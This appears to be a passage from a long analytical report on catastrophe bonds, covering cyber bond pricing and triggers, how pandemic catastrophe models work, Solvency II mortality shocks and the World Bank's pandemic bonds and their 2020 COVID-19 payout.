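In total, Beazley pays about $25 million a year for cover with a modelled average loss of $3.7 million, a multiple of almost seven. The rating agency AM Best puts the average multiple for property catastrophe bonds in 2025 at 2.97 (Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*).

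A multiple of 8.5 suggests that investors think losses are at most about 8.5 times as likely as the model implies, since nobody who expected to lose more than 7% a year would sensibly buy the top layer for 7%. Their actual estimate could be much lower, because the price also includes a charge for tying up money that could all disappear at once. As with the invented coastal houses, that charge can make up most of the price, so the top layer can have the highest multiple while investors earn the smallest margin on it.

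Property bonds also tie up capital, so the charge for doing so can't alone explain why cyber bonds cost more. Cyber bonds have much higher multiples than property bonds of similar expected loss, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*.

Doubt about the models could explain much of the difference. In Guy Carpenter's comparison, a worldwide insured loss of $20 billion was a 1-in-200-year event in the Moody's model, but happened more often than once in 50 years in CyberCube's. If the models differed as much for Beazley's customers, the top layer's expected loss would be at least four times as high in CyberCube's model. An investor who gave the two models equal weight would then multiply the stated expected loss by at least 2.5, reducing the multiple from 8.5 to 3.4 or less. That is close to the property average, although a worldwide portfolio is an imperfect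 guide to Beazley's.

Novelty is another explanation, and spreads have fallen since 2024. Beazley's three bonds from that year had an average expected loss of 1.15% and an average spread of 12.25%. Interpolating between the top two layers of the new bond gives a spread of about 8.3% at the same expected loss, roughly a third less. Gallagher Securities concludes that the "innovation premium" has disappeared, but it arranged the PoleStar bond and so has an interest in that conclusion. AM Best sees some evidence that the novelty premium has shrunk, but also suggests that spreads may have fallen because Beazley and Chubb, another insurer that has issued cyber bonds, explained their portfolios and modelling to investors.

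Longer-run figures also suggest that the cyber premium has not disappeared completely. In the last quarter of 2023, when the first public cyber bonds appeared, their multiples averaged 7.25, compared with 3.4 for natural catastrophe bonds (Artemis). Two years later, the averages were 6.49 for cyber bonds and 2.44 for the whole catastrophe bond market. Cyber bonds had become cheaper for sponsors, but by less than other catastrophe bonds. The comparison is rough because these averages mix layers with different risks.

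Investors may also want compensation for the difficulty of selling cyber bonds. Most are issued under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets banks buy the bonds first and sell them on to large institutions (*How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital*). The format makes resale easier, but Pain found in 2024 that there was still little trading and a narrow group of investors. Thin trading makes the prices of existing bonds less informative. Just after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Artemis saw no notable changes for cyber bonds in brokers' price sheets. Investors may have judged correctly that the bonds were safe, or there may have been too few trades to move the prices.

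The remaining explanation is correlation with financial markets. Pension funds like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida rarely moves the world's stock markets. A cyberattack that stopped thousands of companies from operating could cause losses on a cyber bond and on a fund's shares in the same week, and Pain reports that this worries investors. The investment manager Man Group describes cyber risk as "orthogonal to other perils" (Artemis). That is a fair argument for adding it to a fund that otherwise holds hurricane and earthquake bonds, but a pension fund with large holdings in technology companies still has reason to worry.

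Nobody has separated these effects, and doing so would be difficult with so few bonds. The same problem would affect any attempt to infer probabilities from the prices of the proposed catastrophe bonds for AI harms.

### What makes the bonds pay

Sponsors have tried several kinds of trigger for cyber risk.

| Bond and sponsor | Amount | What decides payment |
|---|---|---|
| PoleStar Re 2026-1, Beazley | $300 million | Beazley's own loss from one event |
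| East Lane Re VII 2026-1, Chubb | $150 million | Losses added up over a year |
| Matterhorn Re (2023), Swiss Re | $50 million | The insurance industry's loss from one event, as estimated by the data company PERILS |
| Cumulus Re 2026-1, Hannover Re | $35 million | Length of an outage at a major cloud provider |

With a per-event trigger, somebody has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. Suppose criminals exploit the same software flaw in March and again in May, and each wave costs Beazley $300 million. The lowest layer pays in full if the two waves count as one event, but no layer pays if they count as two. Pain found that cyber bonds differed in how they defined an event and in their exclusions for war and critical infrastructure, so two bonds with the same attachment point can cover different risks.

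Chubb's bond avoids part of this problem because it covers total losses for the year. AM Best would have expected this broader cover to have a higher multiple, but Chubb's multiple fell from 6.7 in 2024 to 5.4.

Hannover Re's bond has a parametric trigger. It pays after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in specified US and European regions. Parametrix, which specialises in cloud outages, helped to structure the bond. Its *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* explains that the regions are grouped into three tiers by how much loss an outage there could cause, each with its own payout formula. Investors need to understand only the reliability of some data centres, without examining Hannover Re's customers or predicting how a court would read their policies.

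Cumulus Re pays out based on cloud downtime rather than insurers' losses, so it carries basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match the losses. On 20 October 2025, AWS had an outage that CyberCube estimated would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million (Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025)). The version of Cumulus Re then in force did not pay. This was consistent with the bond's purpose, since it is for catastrophes and Parametrix did not consider the outage one. But a failure confined to one service, such as email, might not count as downtime in a cloud region, even if it cost insurers a lot.

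### A quiet market in 2026

Sponsors raised $450 million from public cyber bonds in the last quarter of 2025, the most in any quarter until then, and the total outstanding reached $1.235 billion. But by early September 2026, the only new cyber catastrophe bond of the year was the privately placed renewal of Cumulus Re.

The reason seems to be cheap reinsurance rather than investors' fear. Brittany Baker of CyberCube says in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that reinsurers were offering cover at lower prices and that investors wanted more cyber bonds than sponsors wanted to sell. *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge* (Willard, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P also thinks ample reinsurance is keeping the market small.

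The public bonds from 2023, worth $415 million, were due to mature around the start of 2026. If they all did so on schedule, about $820 million of public cyber bonds remained. Pain cites a rough estimate of $400 billion to $450 billion for the combined limits of all cyber insurance, so the remaining bonds cover about 0.2% of that. The bonds show that investors will accept some cyber catastrophe risk at a price, but not that they would accept most of it.

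On 23 November 2026, Beazley offered a fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond of at least $200 million (Evans (2026), in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Part of this may replace an older $160 million PoleStar bond, whose two-and-a-half-year term ends at about the same time. Beazley has also set up a platform for cyber investment funds with the specialist manager Integral ILS, which would give investors another way to take on cyber risk (Evans (2026), in *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform*).

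### Does Claude Mythos change the risk?

RMS's probabilities for PoleStar date from late 2025. By spring 2026, insurers were discussing Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that it could greatly increase the speed and scale of losses and make them more systemic (Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026)).

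Man Group is less worried about the bonds themselves. It expects their high attachment points and per-event triggers to give investors meaningful protection, even once more advanced AI models are widely available (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

Whether Man Group is right depends on which losses AI increases. If criminals use it to carry out many more separate attacks that each cost Beazley $50 million, investors in PoleStar lose nothing. Investors in Chubb's bond might, because those losses add up over the year. If AI doubles the rate of events of every size, the chance of a loss above $1 billion rises from 0.98% to about 1.95%. If it instead doubles the cost of every event, that chance rises to 2.33%, which was previously the chance of a loss above $500 million. A high attachment point doesn't protect investors against either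 change. PoleStar's structure therefore protects them much better against an increase in small attacks than against the larger, systemic attacks that Arch worries about.

The new PoleStar bond is Beazley's first since this debate began. A higher multiple than last year's would suggest that investors think the risk is greater than modeled, but a lower one would be ambiguous, because cheap reinsurance also pushes multiples down.

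## How pandemic catastrophe models work

Pandemic modellers have better science to work with than cyber modellers. Epidemiologists have measured how infections spread for more than a century, and viruses, unlike cyberattackers, don't choose their targets. But very large pandemics are about as rare as very large cyberattacks, so modellers still have to simulate most of their event set.

The most detailed public account of such a model is in Disease Control Priorities, a World Bank series on health policy. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, reports the results, and the annex to *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* describes the method. Six of the seven authors work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company that produced the simulations, and the code is not public.

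### From an infected animal to a global outbreak

Each simulated outbreak begins when a virus passes from an animal to one person. For influenza, the model draws the time between pandemics from a distribution with a mean of about 30 years. Coronaviruses like those behind SARS and COVID-19 emerge at a rate of 0.114 a year, or about once every nine years. Those like MERS, which people often catch from camels, emerge at least 15 times a quarter but spread too poorly to cause lasting outbreaks. The model chooses where each outbreak starts using risk maps of animal hosts, living conditions and past outbreaks. In the simulations, 34% of influenza pandemics start in Asia and 18% in Africa.

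The computer then draws the virus's characteristics. The most important are its R0, the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, and its case fatality, the share of infected people who die. For influenza, R0 ranges from 1 to 3, and 73% of draws fall between 1.7 and 2.1. Case fatality ranges from 0.017% to 29%, and most draws are near the low end.

The spread follows the same kind of equations as the malware epidemics above, with an extra stage for people who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. In simple form:

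dS/dt = −λS

dE/dt = λS − εE

dI/dt = εE − γI

dR/dt = (1 − f)γI

dD/dt = fγI

People move from susceptible (S) to exposed (E) to infectious (I), and then recover (R) or die (D). Here 1/ε is the average incubation period, 1/γ is the average infectious period and f is the case fatality. The daily risk of infection is

λ = R_t × γ × I/N

where N is the population and R_t is the number of people each case would infect under current conditions if everyone were still susceptible. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are infectious for four days each, and R_t is 1.7. Then λ is 1.7 × 0.25 × 100/1,000,000, or 0.00425% a day. About 42 people catch the virus each day, which makes 170 over four days, or 1.7 for each infectious person.

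The full model adds hospital patients, vaccinated people and unreported cases. It also moves a random whole number of people between stages, so the same virus can die out after three cases in one run and spread worldwide in another.

The model tracks these stages separately in thousands of local populations. Every simulated day, some exposed and infectious people fly to other places, in proportion to real air traffic, and others commute to neighbouring districts. SARS spread through air travel in 2003, after one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom then flew to five countries.

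Governments respond after a delay that depends on each country's preparedness score. Public measures such as distancing then lower R_t over two weeks. A coronavirus vaccine arrives after 120 to 600 days and protects 50% to 80% of those who receive it. An influenza vaccine takes at least 180 days and, in some runs, never arrives.

The annex describes two sample runs:

| | Outbreak starting in Canada | Outbreak starting in Turkey |
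|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| R_t after public measures | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Case fatality | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Infections | 686 million | 1.8 billion |
| Deaths | 12.3 million | 83.3 million |

Without public measures or vaccines, a virus with an R0 of 1.7 would eventually infect about 69% of a well-mixed population. The Canadian run infects 9% of the world and the Turkish run 23%, although the two viruses are about equally contagious. The difference arises partly because R_t stays just above 1 in the Turkish run and falls just below 1 in the Canadian one. The Turkish outbreak also goes unnoticed until 25 people have died, compared with five in Canada. With 2.6 times the infections and 2.6 times the case fatality, it kills almost seven times as many people.

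Finally, the model splits the deaths by age and country. Averaged over all simulated years, pandemics kill 15 in every 10,000 people aged 80 or over each year, compared with 3 in 10,000 aged 20 to 39. The average for all ages is 5 in 10,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2 in 10,000 in the United States.

### The curve in deaths

The computer repeats all this until it has 100,000 versions of next year. The curve comes from ranking these years by total deaths, as with an aggregate curve in dollars, and all of an outbreak's deaths count towards the year in which it starts. Madhav and colleagues publish these points for influenza and coronaviruses:

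| Return period | Deaths worldwide | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,400 | 0.002 |
| 20 years | 5.6 million | 7.2 |
| 35 years | 22 million | 28 |
| 50 years | 35 million | 45 |
| 100 years | 68 million | 86 |
| 200 years | 110 million | 150 |
| 1,000 years | 220 million | 280 |

Deaths average 2.5 million a year, of which influenza causes 1.6 million, but nine years in ten have 1,400 deaths or fewer. Only 1.4% of outbreaks kill more than 50 million people, but these cause 68% of all deaths. Ebola and similar diseases add an average of only 26,000 deaths a year because they spread less easily.

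The curve steepens as deaths increase, so it does not follow a single power law. Its tail index is about 0.4 between the 20-year and 35-year points, which indicates an extremely heavy tail, and about 2 between the 100-year and 1,000-year points. The curve has to steepen eventually because deaths cannot exceed the world's population.

Madhav and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2% to 3% chance of starting in any year, which means one every 33 to 50 years on average. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) gave the same range in an earlier version for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The estimate depends on which deaths are counted. It compares the 6.5 million deaths that governments had reported by the end of 2022 with a version of the event set that also includes only reported deaths. But Madhav and colleagues think COVID-19 directly killed 11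 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021 alone. On the curve in the table, which includes unreported deaths, a toll of that size has a yearly chance of about 4%.

Other methods give similar estimates for a pandemic of this size. The forecasting company Airfinity estimated a 27.5% chance of one by 2033, or 3.2% a year, according to Fortune (2023). Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, fitted a curve to epidemics between 1600 and 1945, without using simulations. They found that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years, or 1.7% a year. (These are the figures as first published, before the journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023).) The three estimates use different definitions of such a pandemic, since Marani and colleagues measure deaths per year as a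 share of world population.

Estimates differ more for larger pandemics. AIR Worldwide (2016) gives a return period of about 100 years for an influenza pandemic in its event set that kills 22.8 million people. In the table above, a toll of 22 million has a return period of 35 years, and the 100-year toll is three times as high. This gap is about as wide as the one between the cyber vendors, though AIR's return period may refer to insurers' losses rather than deaths, and its model is ten years old.

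"Another 1918" can also mean either a pandemic that kills the same share of people or one caused by a similar virus. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 1.1% of humanity, which would be at least 87 million people today. By one estimate from AIR's model, a similar virus would appear once in 100 to 200 years and would now kill fewer people, 21 to 33 million, because medicine has improved.

### Turning deaths into dollars

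Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated that influenza pandemics cost the world an average of $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of its income. They gave severe pandemics a yearly chance of 1.6% and an average toll of 58 deaths per 10,000 people, and milder ones a chance of 2% and a toll of 2.5. The expected number of deaths per 10,000 people is then

1.6% × 58 + 2% × 2.5 = 0.98

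or 720,000 a year in a world of 7.35 billion people.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) put a dollar value on these deaths using research on how much income people will give up to avoid a small risk of dying. They valued each extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death at 1.6% of a year's income per head in rich countries, falling to 0.7% in the poorest. In a country with an income of $50,000 per head, 1.6% is $800. If 10,000 people each face the extra risk, one dies on average, so the loss is $8 million per death (the "value of a statistical life"). Fan, Jamison and Summers then adjusted this value for age, using the years a person could still expect to live compared with someone aged 35.

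The deaths are valued at $490 billion a year. Earlier studies had put the average loss of income at $80 billion, so most of the cost depends on the dollar value assigned to each life. Losses are highest in lower-middle-income countries, at 1.6% of income, and lowest in rich countries, at 0.3%.

The estimated return period of a severe pandemic also depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail. For severe pandemics in the United States, the authors used a curve that approaches a power law in the tail, with an index of 1.33. On this curve, a pandemic that kills 30 in 10,000 Americans has a return period of 875 years, close to the 1,000 years in AIR's model. On an exponential curve with the same expected deaths from severe pandemics, the return period would be 27 million years.

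The newer average of 2.5 million deaths is more than three times 720,000. Coronaviruses account for about half the difference, but influenza deaths alone more than doubled. In 2018, Fan and colleagues noted that an earlier estimate by Madhav's team was substantially lower than their own. Madhav's team has since added coronaviruses, corrected for unreported deaths and updated the population figures, which explains part of the rise.

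### What life insurers hold capital against

The standard formula for capital under the EU's Solvency II rules includes a pandemic-like shock. EIOPA's *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module* requires a life insurer to calculate its loss if mortality rates rose by 0.15 percentage points for the next 12 months. An insurer that covers a million people for €100,000 each would pay for 1,500 extra deaths, or €150 million, less any reserves it already holds for those policies. A separate test covers the risk that an insurer has misjudged how long its customers live, and assumes that mortality rates rise permanently by 15% (Better Regulation's *Article 137 Mortality risk sub-module* (2015)).

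COVID-19 came close to the 12-month Solvency II shock in some places and exceeded it in others. Madhav and colleagues list the World Health Organization's estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for 2020 and 2021 combined. There were 19 per 10,000 people worldwide, 18 in the region of western Europe and Canada, 28 in the United States and 59 in central and eastern Europe. These average about 9, 9, 14 and 30 a year, and the last figure is twice the shock.

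Eastern European life insurers did not necessarily lose twice what the formula assumes, because people with life insurance tend to be younger and healthier than the population, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. The formula's shock adds the same 15 deaths per 10,000 at every age. This multiplies the risk by 2.5 for 35-year-olds with a normal risk of 10 in 10,000, but raises it by only 3% for 80-year-olds with a normal risk of 500 in 10,000. That pattern is more like the 1918 pandemic than COVID-19, because influenza killed unusually many young adults in 1918.

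Whether 15 deaths per 10,000 is a reasonable 1-in-200-year shock depends on the model. AIR's 100-year pandemic kills about 9 in 10,000 people in Britain and 8 in France over 17 months, so 15 looks sensible for a 200-year event. Madhav and colleagues' 200-year pandemic kills 150 in 10,000 people worldwide, ten times the shock. The death rate would be lower in rich countries, and the deaths could be spread over two or three years, but the shock would probably still be too small.

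### Why different policies pay for different losses

AIR's pandemic scenario causes $76.2 billion in life insurance losses. AIR calls this a global figure, but it equals the sum for the seven rich countries in its table. Those countries have 628,000 of the 22.8 million deaths, so the other 97% of deaths add nothing to the total. Life insurance losses are therefore a poor measure of a pandemic's size unless one knows where the dead lived and what coverage they had.

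Health insurers pay for treatment whether or not the patient survives. AIR estimates US health insurance losses at $64.2 billion, nearly twice the $33.8 billion for US life insurance. A virus that hospitalized many people but killed few would widen that gap.

Other claims can arise without anyone falling ill. If a city bans large gatherings, a concert organiser may claim on an event-cancellation policy that doesn't exclude disease. A restaurant that has to close may get nothing from its business-interruption policy, because standard policies pay for lost income only after physical damage to the premises. Some policies also cover losses from disease or closure orders, and the wording of this extra cover led to many court cases during COVID-19. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided largely in favour of policyholders, while most US courts sided with insurers.

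A strict early lockdown can therefore reduce life and health claims while increasing the other two kinds. Fan and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that a pandemic as severe as 1918 would cut the world's economic output by about 5%, and that efforts to avoid infection would cause about 60% of this loss. To get its total losses, an insurer has to apply each kind of policy to each simulated outbreak. It can't just multiply a curve in deaths by an average cost per death. AIR's model covers life and health losses but leaves out event cancellation, travel and liability. AIR expects the economic loss to be far larger than the insured loss.

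### How much history supports the curve

The rate for SARS-like coronaviruses, 0.1142857 a year, equals 4 divided by 35, which suggests that it comes from four outbreaks in 35 years. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one outbreak every 32 years to one every 3.5 years.

The past century also fits the curve poorly. No influenza or coronavirus pandemic that began between 1919 and 2018 killed as large a share of humanity as 10 million deaths would be today. The closest was the influenza of 1957, equivalent to at most 4 million deaths. The model gives a toll of at least 10 million a yearly chance of 4.2%, so if that had applied throughout, a century without one would have had a chance of only about 1.4%. For a toll of 25 million, with a yearly chance of 2.6%, the figure is 7%. (The model leaves out HIV, which has killed tens of millions of people since the 1980s,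 because it now circulates permanently.)

Madhav and colleagues reply that their simulations describe next year, not the last hundred years. People now fly far more and live closer together, and the team cites research that outbreaks from animals are becoming more frequent and more severe. Besides the few large pandemics, the model uses smaller outbreaks for data on incubation, contagiousness and fatality. As a test, the team simulated the 2009 influenza pandemic. In most countries, simulated cases peaked within a few weeks of the actual peak, which is good evidence for the travel part of the model. The simulated deaths matched less well in poorer countries, perhaps because many deaths there went unrecorded.

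In *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that outbreaks are clearly increasing. They found that influential papers had confused the discovery of viruses with their emergence, and argue that better testing can make outbreaks seem more frequent. They don't examine this model, but the objection applies to any rate based on recent outbreak counts. They also object that the 1918 flu pandemic, which happened before antibiotics existed, dominates one widely used average of pandemic deaths.

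The annex tests how much a trend in the yearly chance of a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths would matter. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of such a pandemic in the next 25 years is 66%. It is 57% if the yearly chance falls by 2% a year and 88% if it rises by 5% a year. Over five years the range is only 18% to 21%, so the trend matters much less than the starting level for an insurer that renews its cover every few years.

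Medicine could quickly change the annual chance of a pandemic. Airfinity estimated that strong defences, including vaccines within 100 days of a new pathogen's discovery, would cut the chance of a COVID-19-like pandemic within ten years from 27.5% to 8% (Middle East Insurance Review's *A new COVID-19 like pandemic could arise in next 10 years* (2023)). The annual chance would fall from 3.2% to 0.8%, a difference larger than the gap between most of the published estimates.

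### Behaviour in a very deadly pandemic

People would probably react more strongly to a virus that kills one in ten than to one that kills one in a thousand, but the annex ties the response to a country's preparedness. For influenza, it assumes that public measures reduce R0 by only 3% to 10%. With an R0 of 1.9, a 10% reduction from the start would lower the share of people eventually infected from 77% to about 70%. But in the two sample runs, public measures reduce R0 by about 40%. Marani and colleagues cite modelling estimates that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without restrictions. Because influenza causes almost two-thirds of the average deaths in the model, a stronger response could lower the upper part of the curve considerably.

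Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions might fail in an extreme pandemic. The death toll could be lower than they estimate if mass quarantine saved many lives, or far higher if society collapsed. They rely partly on expert judgement because only one influenza pandemic tested modern public health systems between 1980 and 2020.

The published confidence intervals reflect only the randomness of the simulation, not any of this uncertainty. For the 200-year toll of 110 million, the interval is 100 to 140 million. The annex is also inconsistent about the timing of public measures. Its text lists timing among the strongest influences on the size of an outbreak, but its results table gives timing a correlation of 0.002, compared with 0.41 for R0. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the code.

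### Laboratory accidents and deliberate release

Every outbreak in Madhav and colleagues' event set begins with an animal. They leave out laboratory accidents and biological attacks because these would require further models of safety practices in particular laboratories and of terrorists' abilities and strategies. They say modellers could build these models and connect them to the rest of the framework. Once a virus is spreading, most of the later steps in the model would be the same, although an attacker might release it in several cities at once or choose one that resists existing vaccines.

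Some pandemics counted as natural in the data may have been laboratory accidents. Scientists disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from an animal or from laboratory research, and Bell and colleagues think the evidence for a laboratory origin is growing. If it came from a laboratory, a modeller who counts it as natural will overestimate the rate of natural pandemics but may still get the total rate about right. That error would matter little to a life insurer, but a good deal to a government deciding whether to spend prevention money on farms or on laboratories.

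Outbreaks caused by accidents and attacks would be simple to add to the curve if anyone knew their rate. Suppose that together they had a 0.1% yearly chance of killing more than 220 million people. Natural outbreaks have the same chance, so the combined chance would double, and the return period would fall from 1,000 years to 500. The chance of at least 10 million deaths would rise only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Leaving out accidents and attacks could therefore have little effect on the estimated chance of another COVID-19 but make the estimated chance of the most extreme pandemics far too low.

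## The World Bank pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank sold the first catastrophe bonds meant to fund the response to epidemics in poor countries. The bonds backed its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which the Bank had launched a year earlier because donors had responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the facility would pass it on to affected countries and the aid agencies working there.

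Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and insurance companies took on another $105 million of risk through swap contracts with the same payment conditions. According to World Bank (2017), AIR Worldwide was the only modeller. It was also the calculation agent, so it decided whether an outbreak had met the conditions.

The eligible countries were members of the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries. They paid nothing for the cover because donors led by Germany and Japan paid the premiums. The facility also had a smaller "cash window" of donated money, which its steering body could spend on outbreaks that didn't meet the conditions.

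The bonds and swaps came in two classes. The modelled probabilities and risk margins below are from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, and the coupons are from the World Bank.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
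| Chance of any loss (attachment) | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Coupon above Libor | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Risk margin | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Risk margin divided by expected loss | 1.9 | 1.5 |

### What the price implied

The coupon and the risk margin differ by 0.4 percentage points in both classes, so the gap probably has a single cause. The World Bank has the highest credit rating and can often borrow for less than Libor, which was a benchmark for the interest that banks charged each other. If it paid investors Libor minus 0.4% for the use of their money and 6.9% for the pandemic risk, the Class A coupon would be Libor plus 6.5%. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) adds the 6.9% directly to Libor, which slightly overstates what investors received. The risk margin is the better figure for calculating price multiples because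 it is the payment for the risk.

The multiples of 1.9 and 1.5 are lower than the 5.1 to 8.5 on Beazley's cyber bond. Higher expected losses explain part of the difference, as they did between Beazley's layers, but investors in the pandemic bonds also accepted a smaller return above the expected loss, at 3.3 and 3.8 percentage points. Strong demand let the World Bank cut the bonds' margins from initial guidance of at least 7.25% and 12.25%.

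The Class A figures also give a rough idea of how AIR divided the risk between influenza and coronaviruses. An influenza payout would take all of the investors' money, but a coronavirus could take at most 16.67%. If p is the chance of an influenza payout and q the chance of a coronavirus payout, then

p + q = 4.92%

p + 0.1667q = 3.57%

which gives p = 3.3% and q = 1.6%. Influenza would therefore trigger a payout about once in 30 years, and a coronavirus about once in 60. Thirty years is also roughly the average gap between influenza pandemics in the simulations by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues. AIR apparently expected nearly every influenza pandemic to trigger a full payout, however mild it was.

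If the swaps had the same prices as the bonds, donors paid about $36 million a year for cover with an expected payout of $21 million. Over three years the premiums would come to $109 million, close to the actual total of $107.2 million in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

### The conditions for a payout

The bonds paid out only if an outbreak met every condition at the same time. One condition was that the disease had to be caused by one of six listed kinds of virus. COVID-19 was unknown in 2017 but qualified because the list included the whole coronavirus family. Nipah virus was not on the list, so the bonds would have paid nothing for a Nipah pandemic, no matter how many people it killed.

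For coronaviruses, the World Bank lists these further conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that belong to IDA or to the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which lends mainly to middle-income countries, including China.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- The rolling total of cases was at least 250, and more than 20% of cases were confirmed.
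- The number of cases in IDA and IBRD countries was growing exponentially.

The 250-death threshold applied to Class B. Class A investors would lose money only after 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Influenza had a separate test of at least 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. For Ebola, payouts rose in steps, starting at 30% of Class B once confirmed deaths passed 250.

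The growth test caused the most trouble. It required newly reported cases to accelerate over a 12-week period, according to Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing*, and AIR had to calculate it from World Health Organization (WHO) data. For each weekly result, AIR also needed the following week's data, and it issued its report three days after that.

Meenan suggests that the bonds included the test to help show that an outbreak was still getting worse and to reduce the premium by making payouts rarer. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the test, because it made the bonds harder to understand. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist and a leading critic of the bonds, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely.

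The test also covered a different group of countries from the one the money was for. Suppose that new cases in one large middle-income country fall from 20,000 a week to 500, while new cases in 60 poor countries rise from 100 a week to 5,000. The total falls from 20,100 to 5,500, so the outbreak as a whole is not growing, although cases have risen fiftyfold in the countries that need help. (AIR's formula was more complicated, but any formula that uses the combined total has this weakness.)

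### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people. It passed the 250-death threshold by December 2018. By June 2019, confirmed deaths had reached almost 1,400, enough for a 60% payout. If the swaps paid at the same rate as the bonds, Congo's share of Class B would have been $90 million.

Ebola reached Uganda in June 2019 but killed fewer than 20 people there, so the epidemic never met the condition on a second country. Investors lost nothing and kept receiving their premiums. The cash window provided $50 million for this epidemic and $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018.

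Artemis' *World Bank pandemic facility sends another $30m for Ebola response* defends the bonds on the grounds that they were not designed for an outbreak in one country. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, agree, and say that critics should have questioned the choice of covered events and not just the trigger. This describes the contract fairly, but whether an outbreak crosses a border is a poor measure of its harm. An outbreak with 235 deaths in one country and 20 in its neighbour could have released $45 million, while one with 1,400 deaths in a single country released nothing. Ebola can also spread much further in Congo than in Liberia before it reaches a border, because Congo is much larger.

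The conditions suited the West African epidemic of 2014 better. Michael Bennett of the World Bank said the facility could have released about $100 million by July 2014, three months before that much money arrived (Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017)).

Critics also complained that payouts would be too rare. *Consider inequality*, an article from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions. That is about what AIR's probabilities imply. The cover donors bought had a 12.7% chance of paying out each year (3.3% for influenza plus 9.44% for Class B), or about once in eight years, which gives 1.8 expected payouts in 14 years. This match isn't an independent test of the model, because the designers used past outbreaks when they chose the thresholds.

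### COVID-19 failed the growth test, then passed it

The World Bank confirmed 31 December 2019 as the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?*. By late February, more than 2,700 people had died in China, and their deaths counted towards the total because China is an IBRD country. Iran reported 26 deaths on 27 February, so the condition for deaths in a second country was also close to being met.

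Investors tried to sell, and by 2 March some price sheets showed sellers seeking bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for Class B, compared with an average of 45 to 55 cents a week earlier. Bids for Class A fell as low as 75 to 80 cents, although a coronavirus could cost its investors at most 16.67 cents. An influenza pandemic before July was too unlikely to explain the rest of the discount, so prices in such a thin market are a poor guide to what investors expect to lose.

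The 12-week waiting period ended on 23 March. In its first report, in April, AIR found that the outbreak met every condition except growth. Artemis suggests that this may have been because case numbers were falling in China, much as in the invented example. The rating agency DBRS Morningstar then applied the formula to recent trends and estimated that growth could turn positive in late May, as Langton reported in *World Bank’s pandemic bonds could pay out in May*.

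According to AIR's second report, dated 16 April, growth had turned positive on 31 March. By 16 April, COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people. Meenan points out that the bonds could easily not have paid out if new cases reported to the WHO had followed a slightly different path.

The payout was the maximum for a coronavirus. In millions of dollars, it consisted of:

| | Amount at risk | Share lost | Payout |
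|---|---|---|---|
| Class A bonds | 225 | 16.67% | 37.51 |
| Class A swaps | 50 | 16.67% | 8.34 |
| Class B bonds | 95 | 100% | 95.00 |
| Class B swaps | 55 | 100% | 55.00 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 425 | 46% | 195.84 |

(Madhav and colleagues attribute the whole sum to Class A, but Class A provided less than a quarter of it.)

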